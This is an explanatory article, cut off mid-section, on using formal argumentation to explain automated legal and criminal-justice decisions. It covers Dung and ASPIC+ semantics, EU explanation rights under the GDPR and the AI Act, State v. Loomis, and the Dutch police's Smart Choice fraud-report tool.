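# Argumentation-based explanation of automated decisions in criminal justice and legal reasoning

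## What is formal argumentation, and what does it mean to explain a decision with it?

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence and logic that models reasoning as a conflict between arguments. A program builds the arguments for and against a conclusion, works out which of them conflict, and computes which ones survive. The philosopher John Pollock and the AI researcher Ronald Loui started this line of work in 1987, and it has become popular in the study of law, where people argue opposing sides of a case. The Dutch police use a system of this kind on reports of online fraud. Researchers have also used these methods to explain scores produced by other software, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending.

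Ordinary deductive logic suits legal reasoning badly because it is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In legal reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion. A judge who finds that a signed contract binds the buyer has to drop that conclusion on learning that the buyer was nine years old, even though the buyer did sign. *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025), a course text from Utrecht University, attributes this to the way arguments interact. The original argument remains an argument, but the new information makes a stronger counterargument possible.

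### Arguments, rules and attacks

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises and rules that lead to it. Rules can be strict or defeasible. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion. For example, if John was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. A defeasible rule usually holds, but an exception or a stronger rule can override it. "Witnesses usually tell the truth" is defeasible, and so are most legal rules, because they have exceptions.

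Suppose someone buys a phone online from a stranger, pays, and waits. Three arguments are available:

- A: The buyer paid and got nothing, so it is fraud.
- B: The seller gave an address, so the parcel may still come.
- C: A police check found no such address, so the address is false.

One argument attacks another by giving a reason against its premises, its conclusion, or the step between them. C makes an undermining attack on B because it challenges B's premise that the address is real. B makes an undercutting attack on A because it challenges the step from A's premises to its conclusion. It gives a reason to think that a missing parcel is a poor sign of fraud in this situation, without disputing the payment or the missing parcel or proving that the seller is honest. A rebutting attack, which challenges the conclusion, would need an argument that the seller is honest, for example that a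 hundred earlier customers got their phones.

*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014) gives an example closer to the courtroom. A jogger sees John in Holland Park on the morning of a robbery there. Jan reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which rebuts the conclusion that John was in the park. But Jan is a friend of John, who is a suspect, so Jan has a reason to lie. This undercuts the inference from Jan's testimony to its truth. The inference fails even though Jan did testify and nobody has shown that John was not in Amsterdam.

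Strict rules prevent most of these attacks. Anyone who accepts the premises of a strict rule has to accept its conclusion, so an opponent can attack only the premises. If the programmer had written "paid and got nothing, therefore fraud" as a strict rule, B could not attack it, and the seller could only dispute the payment or the missing parcel. The choice between a strict and a defeasible rule therefore determines which objections the program can take into account.

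The outcome of a conflict between arguments also depends on their relative strength. Prakken describes two people who disagree about whether a newspaper may report a politician's illness. One argues that a person's health is private. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister whose illness might affect the work of government, so the public has an interest. The first answers that the illness is unlikely to have that effect, and that privacy takes priority when the likelihood is small. An opponent can attack this argument about priorities like any other argument. Law also has standing priority rules, under which a higher norm beats a lower one, a later norm an earlier one, and a specific norm a general one.

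In ASPIC+, the formal system that Modgil and Prakken describe, an attack on a premise or a conclusion fails if the target is stronger than the attacker. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of priorities. The phone case also needs a priority, because C and the seller's claim that the address is real are reasons against each other. Only C's attack succeeds, because a police check outranks the seller's word.

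### Which arguments survive

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Phan Minh Dung (1995) set aside what arguments are about and defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments paired with a relation recording which argument attacks which. The framework is a graph with arguments as dots and attacks as arrows. If priorities matter, they have already been applied, so each remaining arrow stands for an attack that succeeds. Dung wanted to capture an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", in a form that a computer could use.

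A few definitions do this:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks an argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, the set contains something that attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all of its own members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
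- The grounded extension is what one gets by starting from nothing, taking in every argument that has no attackers, then every argument that those defend, and so on until nothing new comes in.

An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, and in any finite framework one can find it by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set.

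In the phone case, C attacks B and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the empty set trivially defends it, and F(∅) = {C}. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so the next round gives F({C}) = {A, C}. Another round adds nothing, since F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The accepted arguments are A and C, and the conclusion is fraud.

If the police had never checked the address, there would be no C. B would then have no attackers, so F(∅) = {B}. Nothing defends A against B, so F({B}) = {B} and the calculation stops. B is accepted and A is rejected, although the buyer's payment, the missing parcel and the fraud rule have not changed.

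The preferred extension here is the same as the grounded extension. With C present, only three of the eight possible sets of arguments are admissible: the empty set, {C} and {A, C}. The largest is {A, C}, so it is the preferred extension. Dung proved that a framework with no endless chain of attacks has exactly one preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension. In a finite graph, an endless chain means a loop.

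Loops are common in disputes. For example, the seller might produce an electricity bill for the address and argue that it shows the address is real (argument D). If neither the bill nor the police check is ranked above the other, C and D attack each other.

| Arguments | Attacks | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B on A | {B} | {B} |
| A, B, C | C on B, B on A | {A, C} | {A, C} |
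| A, B, C, D | C on B, B on A, C and D on each other | empty | {A, C} and {B, D} |

The preferred extensions are two coherent accounts of the case. In one, the address is false and there was a fraud. In the other, the address is real and the parcel may still arrive. The grounded extension includes neither account. A sceptical reasoner accepts only arguments that belong to every preferred extension, while a credulous reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to at least one. Here a credulous reasoner could accept the fraud argument, but a sceptical one could not.

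Sceptical reasoning seems the easy choice for criminal law. Prakken holds that a judge deciding on guilt must clearly reason sceptically, while a software agent with two conflicting goals may as well pursue one of them. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, adopt the grounded extension for a similar reason. They argue that caution fits best when norms conflict and no priority resolves the conflict, above all where the result is an obligation or a sanction. In the four-argument version of the phone case, B is not accepted but still prevents A from being accepted, so an open question about the address is enough to block the finding of fraud, much as a reasonable doubt would be.

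The grounded extension is cautious, so it can leave out a conclusion that two conflicting arguments both support. Prakken gives the example of Brigt Rykkje, who was born in Holland but has a Norwegian name, and who probably likes ice skating whether Dutch or Norwegian. The two arguments about nationality attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither of them, nor the conclusion about skating. Similarly, if a suspect has two conflicting alibis that both place the suspect far from the crime, the grounded extension could leave out the conclusion that the suspect was far away. Prakken declines to call either method right, and thinks that the sense in which one should accept a conclusion may depend on the setting.

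### What ASPIC+ adds

Dung's graph does not show why C attacks B. ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007, adds the internal structure of the arguments. Its user supplies certain facts, which cannot be attacked, and ordinary facts, which can, along with strict rules, defeasible rules and priorities. The program chains the facts and rules into tree-shaped arguments, with premises at the bottom and a conclusion at the top, and derives the attacks from the trees. The result is an ordinary Dung framework, so the calculation above applies. For every argument one can list the premises, the intermediate conclusions, the defeasible rules and the last rule applied, so a reader can trace each part of a conclusion back to the facts and rules behind it. This record makes argumentation attractive to people who want explanations.

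ASPIC+ is a framework for building argumentation systems, and the results depend heavily on the builder's choices. Modgil and Prakken show this with a professor who snores in a university library. One rule classes snoring as misbehaviour, a second lets the library deny access to people who misbehave, and a third protects professors from being denied access. The second rule is the strongest and the snoring rule the weakest. If the program compares arguments by the last rule each one uses, the professor has to leave. If it compares them by their weakest parts, and the evidence of snoring is weaker than the evidence that this is a professor, the professor stays. Some writers prefer the last-rule method for legal rules, because the conflict is between the two rules about access. Weakest-part comparison seems better for reasoning about facts, where doubt at an early step should carry through to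 the conclusion. Both methods leave a complete trace, so having a trace doesn't settle which one the builder should have used.

A trace also doesn't necessarily give a usable answer to "why?". Saying that an argument is accepted because it belongs to the grounded extension is true but doesn't help the person asking. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, therefore look for the relevant arguments: those that attack the argument in question, directly or through others, and those that defend it. In the phone case, the explanation would be that A is accepted because C defends it against B, its only attacker. They also shorten the explanation. If two accepted arguments both attack a third, either one is sufficient to keep it from being accepted and neither is necessary, so a short explanation can mention just one.

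Rotolo and Sartor explain decisions with facts, rules and priorities, which are more fine-grained than whole arguments. One of their examples adapts Italy's temporary measures against Covid-19. The facts are a positive test, vaccination, old age and no mask. A positive test leads to spread. Spread among the vaccinated points to low lethality, spread among the old points to high lethality, and the rule about age has priority. High lethality leads to the collapse of hospitals, which makes a lockdown obligatory. One can explain the lockdown by the whole chain, by a single fact such as age, by one of the rules, or by the priority of age over vaccination. Contrastive explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome, are also possible. There would be no lockdown if old age were not among the facts. There would also be none if the person wore a mask, because a stronger rule would then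 block the step from a positive test to spread.

### Explaining, justifying and contesting a decision

Writers in this field use "explanation" in several senses. Here it means an account of what led to the decision. A justification gives reasons why the decision is right, whether or not those reasons produced it. Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, challenge a decision and have it changed.

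Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish the first two in much the same way. Explanations describe how a decision was made, and justifications give reasons meant to make it acceptable. The paper illustrates one kind of explanation with a bank that scores loan applicants by their risk of default. A standard method for splitting a score into contributions starts from a base value of 0.4, adds 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for two recent defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The total of 0.8 is over the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. This breakdown shows how the score was reached but gives no reason why a bank should treat low income that way, so it doesn't help an applicant who finds the practice unfair judge whether it is.

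Legal theory has an older version of the distinction. Rotolo and Sartor recall the difference between discovery, the process by which a judge arrives at a view, and the justification that the judge then publishes. Discovery includes hunches and false starts that are never written down, but the two influence each other, since a judge who cannot find a convincing justification may abandon the view. An outsider can also explain a ruling in two ways. A causal explanation identifies what moved the judges, such as their politics, their religion or a bribe. A rational reconstruction sets out the legal reasons that the judges would see as supporting the ruling. Rotolo and Sartor's example is *Dobbs v. Jackson*, the 2022 decision in which the US Supreme Court denied a constitutional right to abortion. Someone who thinks *Dobbs* wrong can still reconstruct the majority's reasoning fairly, and can also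 explain the vote by who appointed the judges.

According to Rotolo and Sartor, justification and rational reconstruction can both consist of arguments for and against a decision, with a calculation on which the arguments for it prevail. They differ in whose beliefs and values supply the reasons. A decision is justified for me if the arguments for it prevail given my beliefs and values, and I explain it rationally if they prevail given the decider's. Rotolo and Sartor call both "explanation", which is reasonable within legal theory because legal theorists mostly care whether reasons are good. But a rational reconstruction assumes that reasons drove the decision, and it would look the same if the judge had taken a bribe. In the stricter sense used here, a set of winning arguments explains a decision only if those arguments led to it.

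Schmude and colleagues (2025) distinguish explainability, which helps people understand a system, from contestability, which lets them challenge and appeal its decisions. Alfrink and colleagues (2022) go further and call for systems that are open and responsive to human intervention throughout their life, during design as well as after a decision. Contestability is closely linked to justification because, according to Kolarova and Schmude (2025), contesting a decision takes access to its rationale, not just knowledge of how the system works. An argumentation framework looks promising for this, since it marks every premise and defeasible step as a place to object. But the graph helps the seller with the electricity bill only if an official will look at the bill, enter D, and act on the new result.

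### Two ways of using argumentation

An argumentation system can make the decision itself and then show the arguments it used. Alternatively, another model can make the decision, and the argumentation system then builds a case for the result. Rotolo and Sartor describe the first approach as reusing the inferences that produced the outcome, and the second as a parallel process meant to mimic an opaque one. Both approaches need someone to supply the rules and concepts from which the system builds arguments.

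Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of argumentation in explainable AI, call the two uses intrinsic and post-hoc. One of their intrinsic examples is a film recommender that uses arguments to decide whether to suggest *Hulk* to a user named Ana, and shows her the undefeated argument against it. They divide post-hoc methods by how closely the argumentation framework matches the model. In a complete match, the framework represents the model exactly. For example, each possible schedule for a set of machines corresponds to one set of arguments, and a conflict inside that set shows why the schedule is inefficient. An approximate match captures only part of what the model does, as in methods that extract rules from a group of neural networks and then argue from those rules. They caution that the boundaries are not sharp and that some methods are hybrids.

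The difference between these uses matters a great deal to someone facing a decision. If the program described above decides the phone case, then C, B and A are the reason for the outcome, and refuting C changes it. If a neural network flagged the seller and a second program then assembled C, B and A in support, the seller could completely refute C without changing the flag. Those arguments might be good enough to justify the flag even though they had no part in producing it.

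Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) make the strongest claim for the approach in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, arguing that argumentation is the best basis for explaining legal AI because law itself is defeasible, contestable and full of value judgements. They open with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. Their case is persuasive when the argumentation system makes the decision, but much weaker when the arguments are built afterwards. In the Dutch case, a program could have given sound legal arguments for many of the flags, based on a family's income or a missing form, without mentioning nationality.

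## What are people entitled to be told about an automated decision against them?

What people are entitled to be told depends on where they live, who made the decision, and whether a human was involved. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies, and a separate directive covers police and prosecutors. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some uses of AI, on a timetable that legislators changed in July 2026. The United States has no general right of this kind, so defendants there rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process.

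### Companies and most public bodies

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards. Article 15 gives people a right of access to the personal data an organisation holds on them and, where it makes Article 22 decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

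The word "solely" leaves a gap, because one firm often computes a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the score itself now counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract with the person.

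The content of the right became clearer in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for the logic, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which did not match the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, refused to do so because it saw no need for the company to provide more information. CK challenged the refusal in the Vienna administrative court, which asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

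The expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to hand over CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible and show her which of her data the company used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the company used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a company cannot use complexity as a reason to explain nothing.

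The Court based this result on the purpose of the right of access. People may contest an automated decision, and they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court held that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, which lawyers had long disputed because the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble.

The Court suggested that one way to meet the standard is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If CK learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she could check whether the company had her address right. She would still not know why it treats her neighbourhood as a bad sign, or whether it has good reason to, so the explanation would be partial and would not justify the decision.

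If a program decided by weighing arguments, its owner can comply by setting out the winning arguments in plain language. Arguments that a second program assembled afterwards would not be enough, however good they were, because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied". A large argumentation graph could also fail to comply, for the same reason as a formula, even if the program had used it to decide.

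Dun & Bradstreet had also refused to disclose more, claiming that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law precludes Austria's general rule against access that would compromise a trade secret, because a state cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance. CK may still see less than the judge does, and would then have to rely on the judge to notice any errors.

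### Police and prosecutors

CK's victory does not help a suspect much. The GDPR does not apply when authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences. The Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted alongside the GDPR in 2016, applies instead. The GDPR therefore covers a bank that turns down a suspected fraudster, but not a police force that flags the same person. Each member state has to turn the directive into national law, so the details vary by country.

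Article 11 of the directive bans decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises them with appropriate safeguards. The only safeguard the article specifically requires is the right to human intervention. The rights to give one's view and to contest the decision, which the GDPR spells out, appear only in the directive's preamble, as does a right to an explanation. The preamble is not legally binding. Article 11 also forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

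The right of access is weaker too. Under Article 14, a person can obtain the data that the police hold on them and any available information about where it came from. Article 14 includes no right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase on which CK's case depended. Article 15 lets states restrict even this access, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, and the police may withhold their reasons for refusing if giving them would reveal the investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf, but the authority need only tell them that it has done so.

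A person who goes to court is better placed to get an explanation, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned the screening of airline passenger data for signs of terrorism and serious crime, the CJEU held that passengers must be able to understand how the screening criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage, but if a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to find out why such a system had picked someone. The case concerned a specific law on passenger data, so a lawyer would have to argue that the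 same reasoning covers other police tools.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act could fill part of this gap. Under its official wording, given in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This applies only if the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

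The phrase "on the basis of" in Article 86 is much wider than "solely". If a judge reads a risk score before deciding on a sentence, the decision would usually fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 11 of the directive, but could fall within Article 86. The explanation may be less detailed than the one CK won. A court might comply by stating that the tool placed the defendant in the highest risk category and that the judge considered this along with the defendant's record. Article 86 does not require the deployer to disclose the rules or weights, or to state what would have changed the result. EU and national law can also make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

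The text of the list appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Its entries on law enforcement cover systems that the authorities use to:

- assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- serve as polygraphs or similar tools
- evaluate the reliability of evidence
- assess someone's risk of offending or reoffending, or their personality traits or past criminal behaviour
- profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

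The entry on offending covers only assessments that do not rest solely on profiling. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling. The entry on justice covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts.

The Commission's examples of high-risk systems, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, include tools with which courts, probation officers and prisons estimate the risk of reoffending. They also include tools that judge a witness's credibility by checking a statement for consistency and comparing it with verified facts, so a program that reasoned about Jan's testimony in the Holland Park robbery would probably qualify. A map of likely burglaries would not, because it makes no prediction about a particular person. For the courts, the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and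 democratic processes* classes a tool as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case and picks out relevant precedents for the judge, but not a database that the judge searches by keyword. An argumentation system that compares a new case with past ones is therefore high-risk if judges use it.

The Act can also apply to systems whose rules people wrote by hand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives symbolic AI and expert systems a separate code in its list of technologies that inspectors may have to assess.

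The exemption for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do no profiling could matter more. These systems do not count as high-risk even if they are on the list. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an opinion piece warning that operators may use such exemptions to classify their own systems as not high-risk. The people affected would then also lose the right to an explanation.

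### When the AI Act applies

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, which include those for police and courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Older papers give the previous date of 2 August 2026. The postponement covers Chapter III of the Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The amending regulation did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

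It is doubtful whether anyone can yet use the Article 86 right to an explanation against the police. Article 6, which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, is in Chapter III and does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list, which already exists. But under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems in use before December 2027 only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that scored someone in December 2026 with an existing tool would therefore have a strong ground for refusing an explanation until 2030.

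Some of the other postponed duties would make the right to an explanation usable. Deployers would have to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and a person who doesn't know this has no reason to ask for an explanation. For police systems, the Act refers back to the weaker information duties in the Law Enforcement Directive. Makers would have to document how a system works so that the deployer can interpret its output. A deployer might therefore owe someone an explanation before the maker has to provide the documents needed to write it.

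### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American case arose from a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin in 2013. Eric Loomis denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its bar charts put Loomis at high risk on all three scales: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. The judge referred to the risk assessment in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

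Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal record that went into them, but he could not see how COMPAS combined these inputs, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. He argued that this violated due process, since he could not test the accuracy of information the judge had used against him. He also objected that a prediction drawn from groups of offenders denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS took his gender into account.

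In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he had the chance to correct any wrong answers, that a guide from Northpointe described in general terms what the scores drew on, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they rate minority offenders too harshly.

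The court's reply did not address Loomis's complaint. He objected that he could not see how COMPAS used his answers, and checking the answers for errors would not show him that. The warnings may make a judge more careful, but they give a defendant no basis for challenging the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, noted that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS, and she would have accepted Northpointe's offer to file a brief. In Vienna, a company that claims a trade secret has to show the secret to a judge, whereas no judge saw the method in *Loomis*.

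The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis* in 2017, and the law has since developed state by state. That year, the Kansas Court of Appeals held in *State v. Walls* that a sentencing court had violated due process by showing a defendant only a summary of his risk assessment. The ruling gave him access to his answers and scores, but Loomis had already seen his own. Idaho went further with a 2019 statute on the risk assessment tools that courts use before trial. It requires the data and documents behind the tools to be open to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculation of their own scores, and bars anyone from invoking trade secrecy to block discovery in a criminal case. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to the source code of a DNA analysis program under a confidentiality order. These rulings and the Idaho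 statute bind only their own states, and *Loomis* is still the leading authority on secret risk scores at sentencing.

### Four things a person may want to dispute

Loomis lost partly because the court answered a different objection from the one he made. A person can dispute an automated decision at four points and needs different information for each. The seller in the phone fraud example could dispute the decision at all four.

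| Point of dispute | Information the person needs | The seller's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The facts used | The data as recorded, and their source | The police looked up the wrong address |
| The application of a rule to the facts | The rule, its conditions or thresholds, and the step from the facts to the result | The street exists and only the flat number was missing, so the address is not "false" |
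| The rule or model itself | The full rule or model, the reasons for choosing it, the data behind it, and its error rates, including for different groups | A missing parcel is a poor sign of fraud |
| The authority to use it | The law that permits it, the purpose it was built for, and who took the decision | No law lets the police act on the program's result alone |

People are best placed to dispute the facts behind a decision. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive both give them access to their own data, subject to wide exceptions for police work, and even Loomis had access to his. To dispute how a rule was applied, a person needs an explanation of the individual decision. CK won such an explanation, and Article 86 of the AI Act may eventually provide a weaker version. An argumentation system could explain a decision in detail because it records each step from premises to conclusion.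 Disputing a fact corresponds to an undermining attack on an argument, and objecting that a rule does not fit the case often corresponds to an undercutting attack.

Objecting to the rule or model is harder, because the evidence is mostly about other people. CK could not learn from her own file, or from a statement of what would have changed her result, whether the company's scores predict unpaid bills or whether they are wrong more often for women. The scores that the Vienna expert asked for would have given her some of that evidence. A trace of the accepted arguments has the same weakness, because it shows which rules the program applied but not whether they are good ones.

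A challenge to the authority behind an automated decision may not require information about that decision. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked data from several agencies to look for likely benefit fraud. The civil rights groups that brought the case did not need to contest anyone's risk score to win. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because the government would not disclose the risk model and outsiders could not check it.

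## How does the Dutch police's fraud-report system reason?

Since September 2019 the Dutch police have used formal argumentation to advise people who report online trade fraud, such as a fake web shop or a seller on a trading site who takes the money and sends nothing. Their tool, Smart Choice, which they built with Utrecht University, uses the same arguments to reach its advice and to explain it. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), the doctoral thesis that describes its design, reports that people had used the tool more than 300,000 times by 2024.

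### Why the police chose arguments

The police receive about 40,000 of these reports a year. Before Smart Choice, people filled in a web form with fixed fields and a free-text description. An analyst then accepted the report, discarded it, or emailed the person to ask questions. The form was inflexible and often didn't collect facts the analysts needed, so they spent a lot of time on follow-up questions.

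Researchers first tried training a classifier on past reports. Analysts discarded only 16% of reports, and the classifier was much better at recognising accepted reports than discarded ones, with F1 scores of 95.2% and 67.5% respectively. The F1 score accounts for both reports wrongly placed in a category and reports missing from it.

Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports*, objected mainly to the classifier's explanations. The classifier might accept a report because another classifier had given it a probability of 0.8, based on words such as "never" and "tickets". They wanted a reason that makes sense in law, such as that the person reporting the fraud bought tickets from the seller and never received them.

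### Following a report through the tool

Odekerken gives a fictitious report in which someone wanted a PlayStation and contacted a seller through eBay. The seller claimed to live far away in Aberdeen, so they agreed that he would send it. Two weeks later, nothing had arrived. The report leaves out whether the buyer paid, and Odekerken says real reports often have gaps like this.

Smart Choice first searches the text for facts, such as that the product did not arrive, using regular expressions (fixed text patterns). The developers chose these after trying several methods, including machine learning. Pattern matching can produce errors, so the next screen shows the person the facts and lets them correct mistakes.

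From then on the program treats the facts as certain, and no argument can attack them. This is reasonable for a tool that advises the person who supplied the facts, but the seller cannot submit evidence against them, such as an electricity bill for the disputed address. An accepted argument for fraud therefore means only that the buyer's account, if true, meets the program's rules for fraud.

The program then applies its rules, builds the arguments for and against fraud, and computes the grounded extension. If another answer could still change the outcome, it asks a question, which here would be whether the buyer paid. Once no further answer matters, it gives its advice. The rules cover seven conclusions about what should happen next, including accepting the report, consulting a human expert, treating the matter as a civil dispute, and rejecting the report.

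A sample reply in *The National Police Lab AI* (Bex, 2023) tells the person that the system has concluded their case is not fraud because they did not wait at least five days, and recommends not filing an official report "at this point". That phrase matters because the five days come from a police directive on when to accept a complaint, so a person who hasn't waited long enough may still be a victim of fraud.

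According to the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, people can always ignore the advice and file a report, and the police process every report whatever the tool concluded. This protects people who disagree with the advice, but not those who follow mistaken advice not to file. Experiments with citizens suggest that many people do follow the tool's advice.

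The register lists Smart Choice under "other algorithms" rather than "impactful algorithms", and the field for an impact assessment is blank. The tool works only in Dutch and only online, so the police asked TNO, a Dutch research institute, to study whether people could understand and use it. The police followed TNO's recommendations on language and design.

### Nine rules drawn from Article 326

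Smart Choice has 43 rules, which the developers wrote with police experts and the Dutch public prosecution service. Borg and Bex published a simplified set of nine defeasible rules that is small enough to check by hand. They start from Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which they paraphrase as taking money or goods from someone while misleading them through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies.

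| Rule | If | Then usually |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The seller delivered, and the product seems fake | The product is fake |
| R2 | The seller did not deliver and gave no contact details | The parcel will not arrive |
| R3 | The seller did not deliver and gave contact details, and the details are false | The parcel will not arrive |
| R4 | The seller did not deliver and gave contact details, and the details are not false | The parcel may still arrive |
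| R5 | The buyer paid, and the product is fake | Fraud |
| R6 | The buyer paid, the seller did not deliver, and the parcel will not arrive | Fraud |
| R7 | The buyer paid, and the parcel may still arrive | Not fraud |
| R8 | The buyer paid, and the product does not seem fake | Not fraud |
| R9 | The buyer did not pay | Not fraud |

Borg and Bex caution that the police use slightly different rules from these, which are only inspired by the law and were written to make the example more interesting. The most obvious difference is that no rule in the table requires the buyer to wait.

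The police version has no priorities between rules, so if two arguments reach opposite conclusions and nothing else settles the conflict, the system accepts neither. It also has no strict rules. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, explain that writing strict rules safely takes expertise in argumentation, and that leaving them out makes it easier for police staff to change the rules themselves.

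### When to stop asking questions

A program that asks questions must determine when to stop and which questions are worth asking. Odekerken and colleagues call the first problem stability and the second relevance.

Let K be the set of facts known so far, and Q the set of facts that the program could learn by asking, together with their negations. A future of K is any consistent set K′ such that K ⊆ K′ ⊆ Q. In other words, a future keeps everything known so far and may add more answers. Given a set of facts, a conclusion has one of four statuses:

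- Unsatisfiable: there is no argument for it.
- Accepted, which they call "defended": the grounded extension contains an argument for it.
- Out: there are arguments for it, but accepted arguments attack all of them.
- Blocked: there are arguments for it and none is accepted, but at least one has no accepted attacker.

A conclusion is stable in K if it has the same status in every future of K. If it is not stable, the program looks for answers that would make it so. A fact is relevant if it is missing from K but belongs to a future K′ in which the conclusion is stable with some status, and no future of K smaller than K′ makes the conclusion stable with that same status.

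If the buyer never paid, R9 gives an argument for "not fraud". Only rules R5 and R6 conclude fraud, and both require payment. Since a future must be consistent, no later answer can add that the buyer paid, so no argument for fraud can appear. "Not fraud" is accepted in every future and is therefore stable. The program can stop without asking about contact details or the product.

The deployed tool may need to go further, because the police extended its rules to cover attempted fraud, where the buyer realises in time and doesn't pay. The program also stops only when all seven of its conclusions are stable, so settling whether fraud occurred may not be enough.

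Now suppose the buyer paid, nothing came, and the seller gave contact details. Leave R8 aside for the moment. No rule yet leads to a conclusion about fraud, and what matters is whether the details are false:

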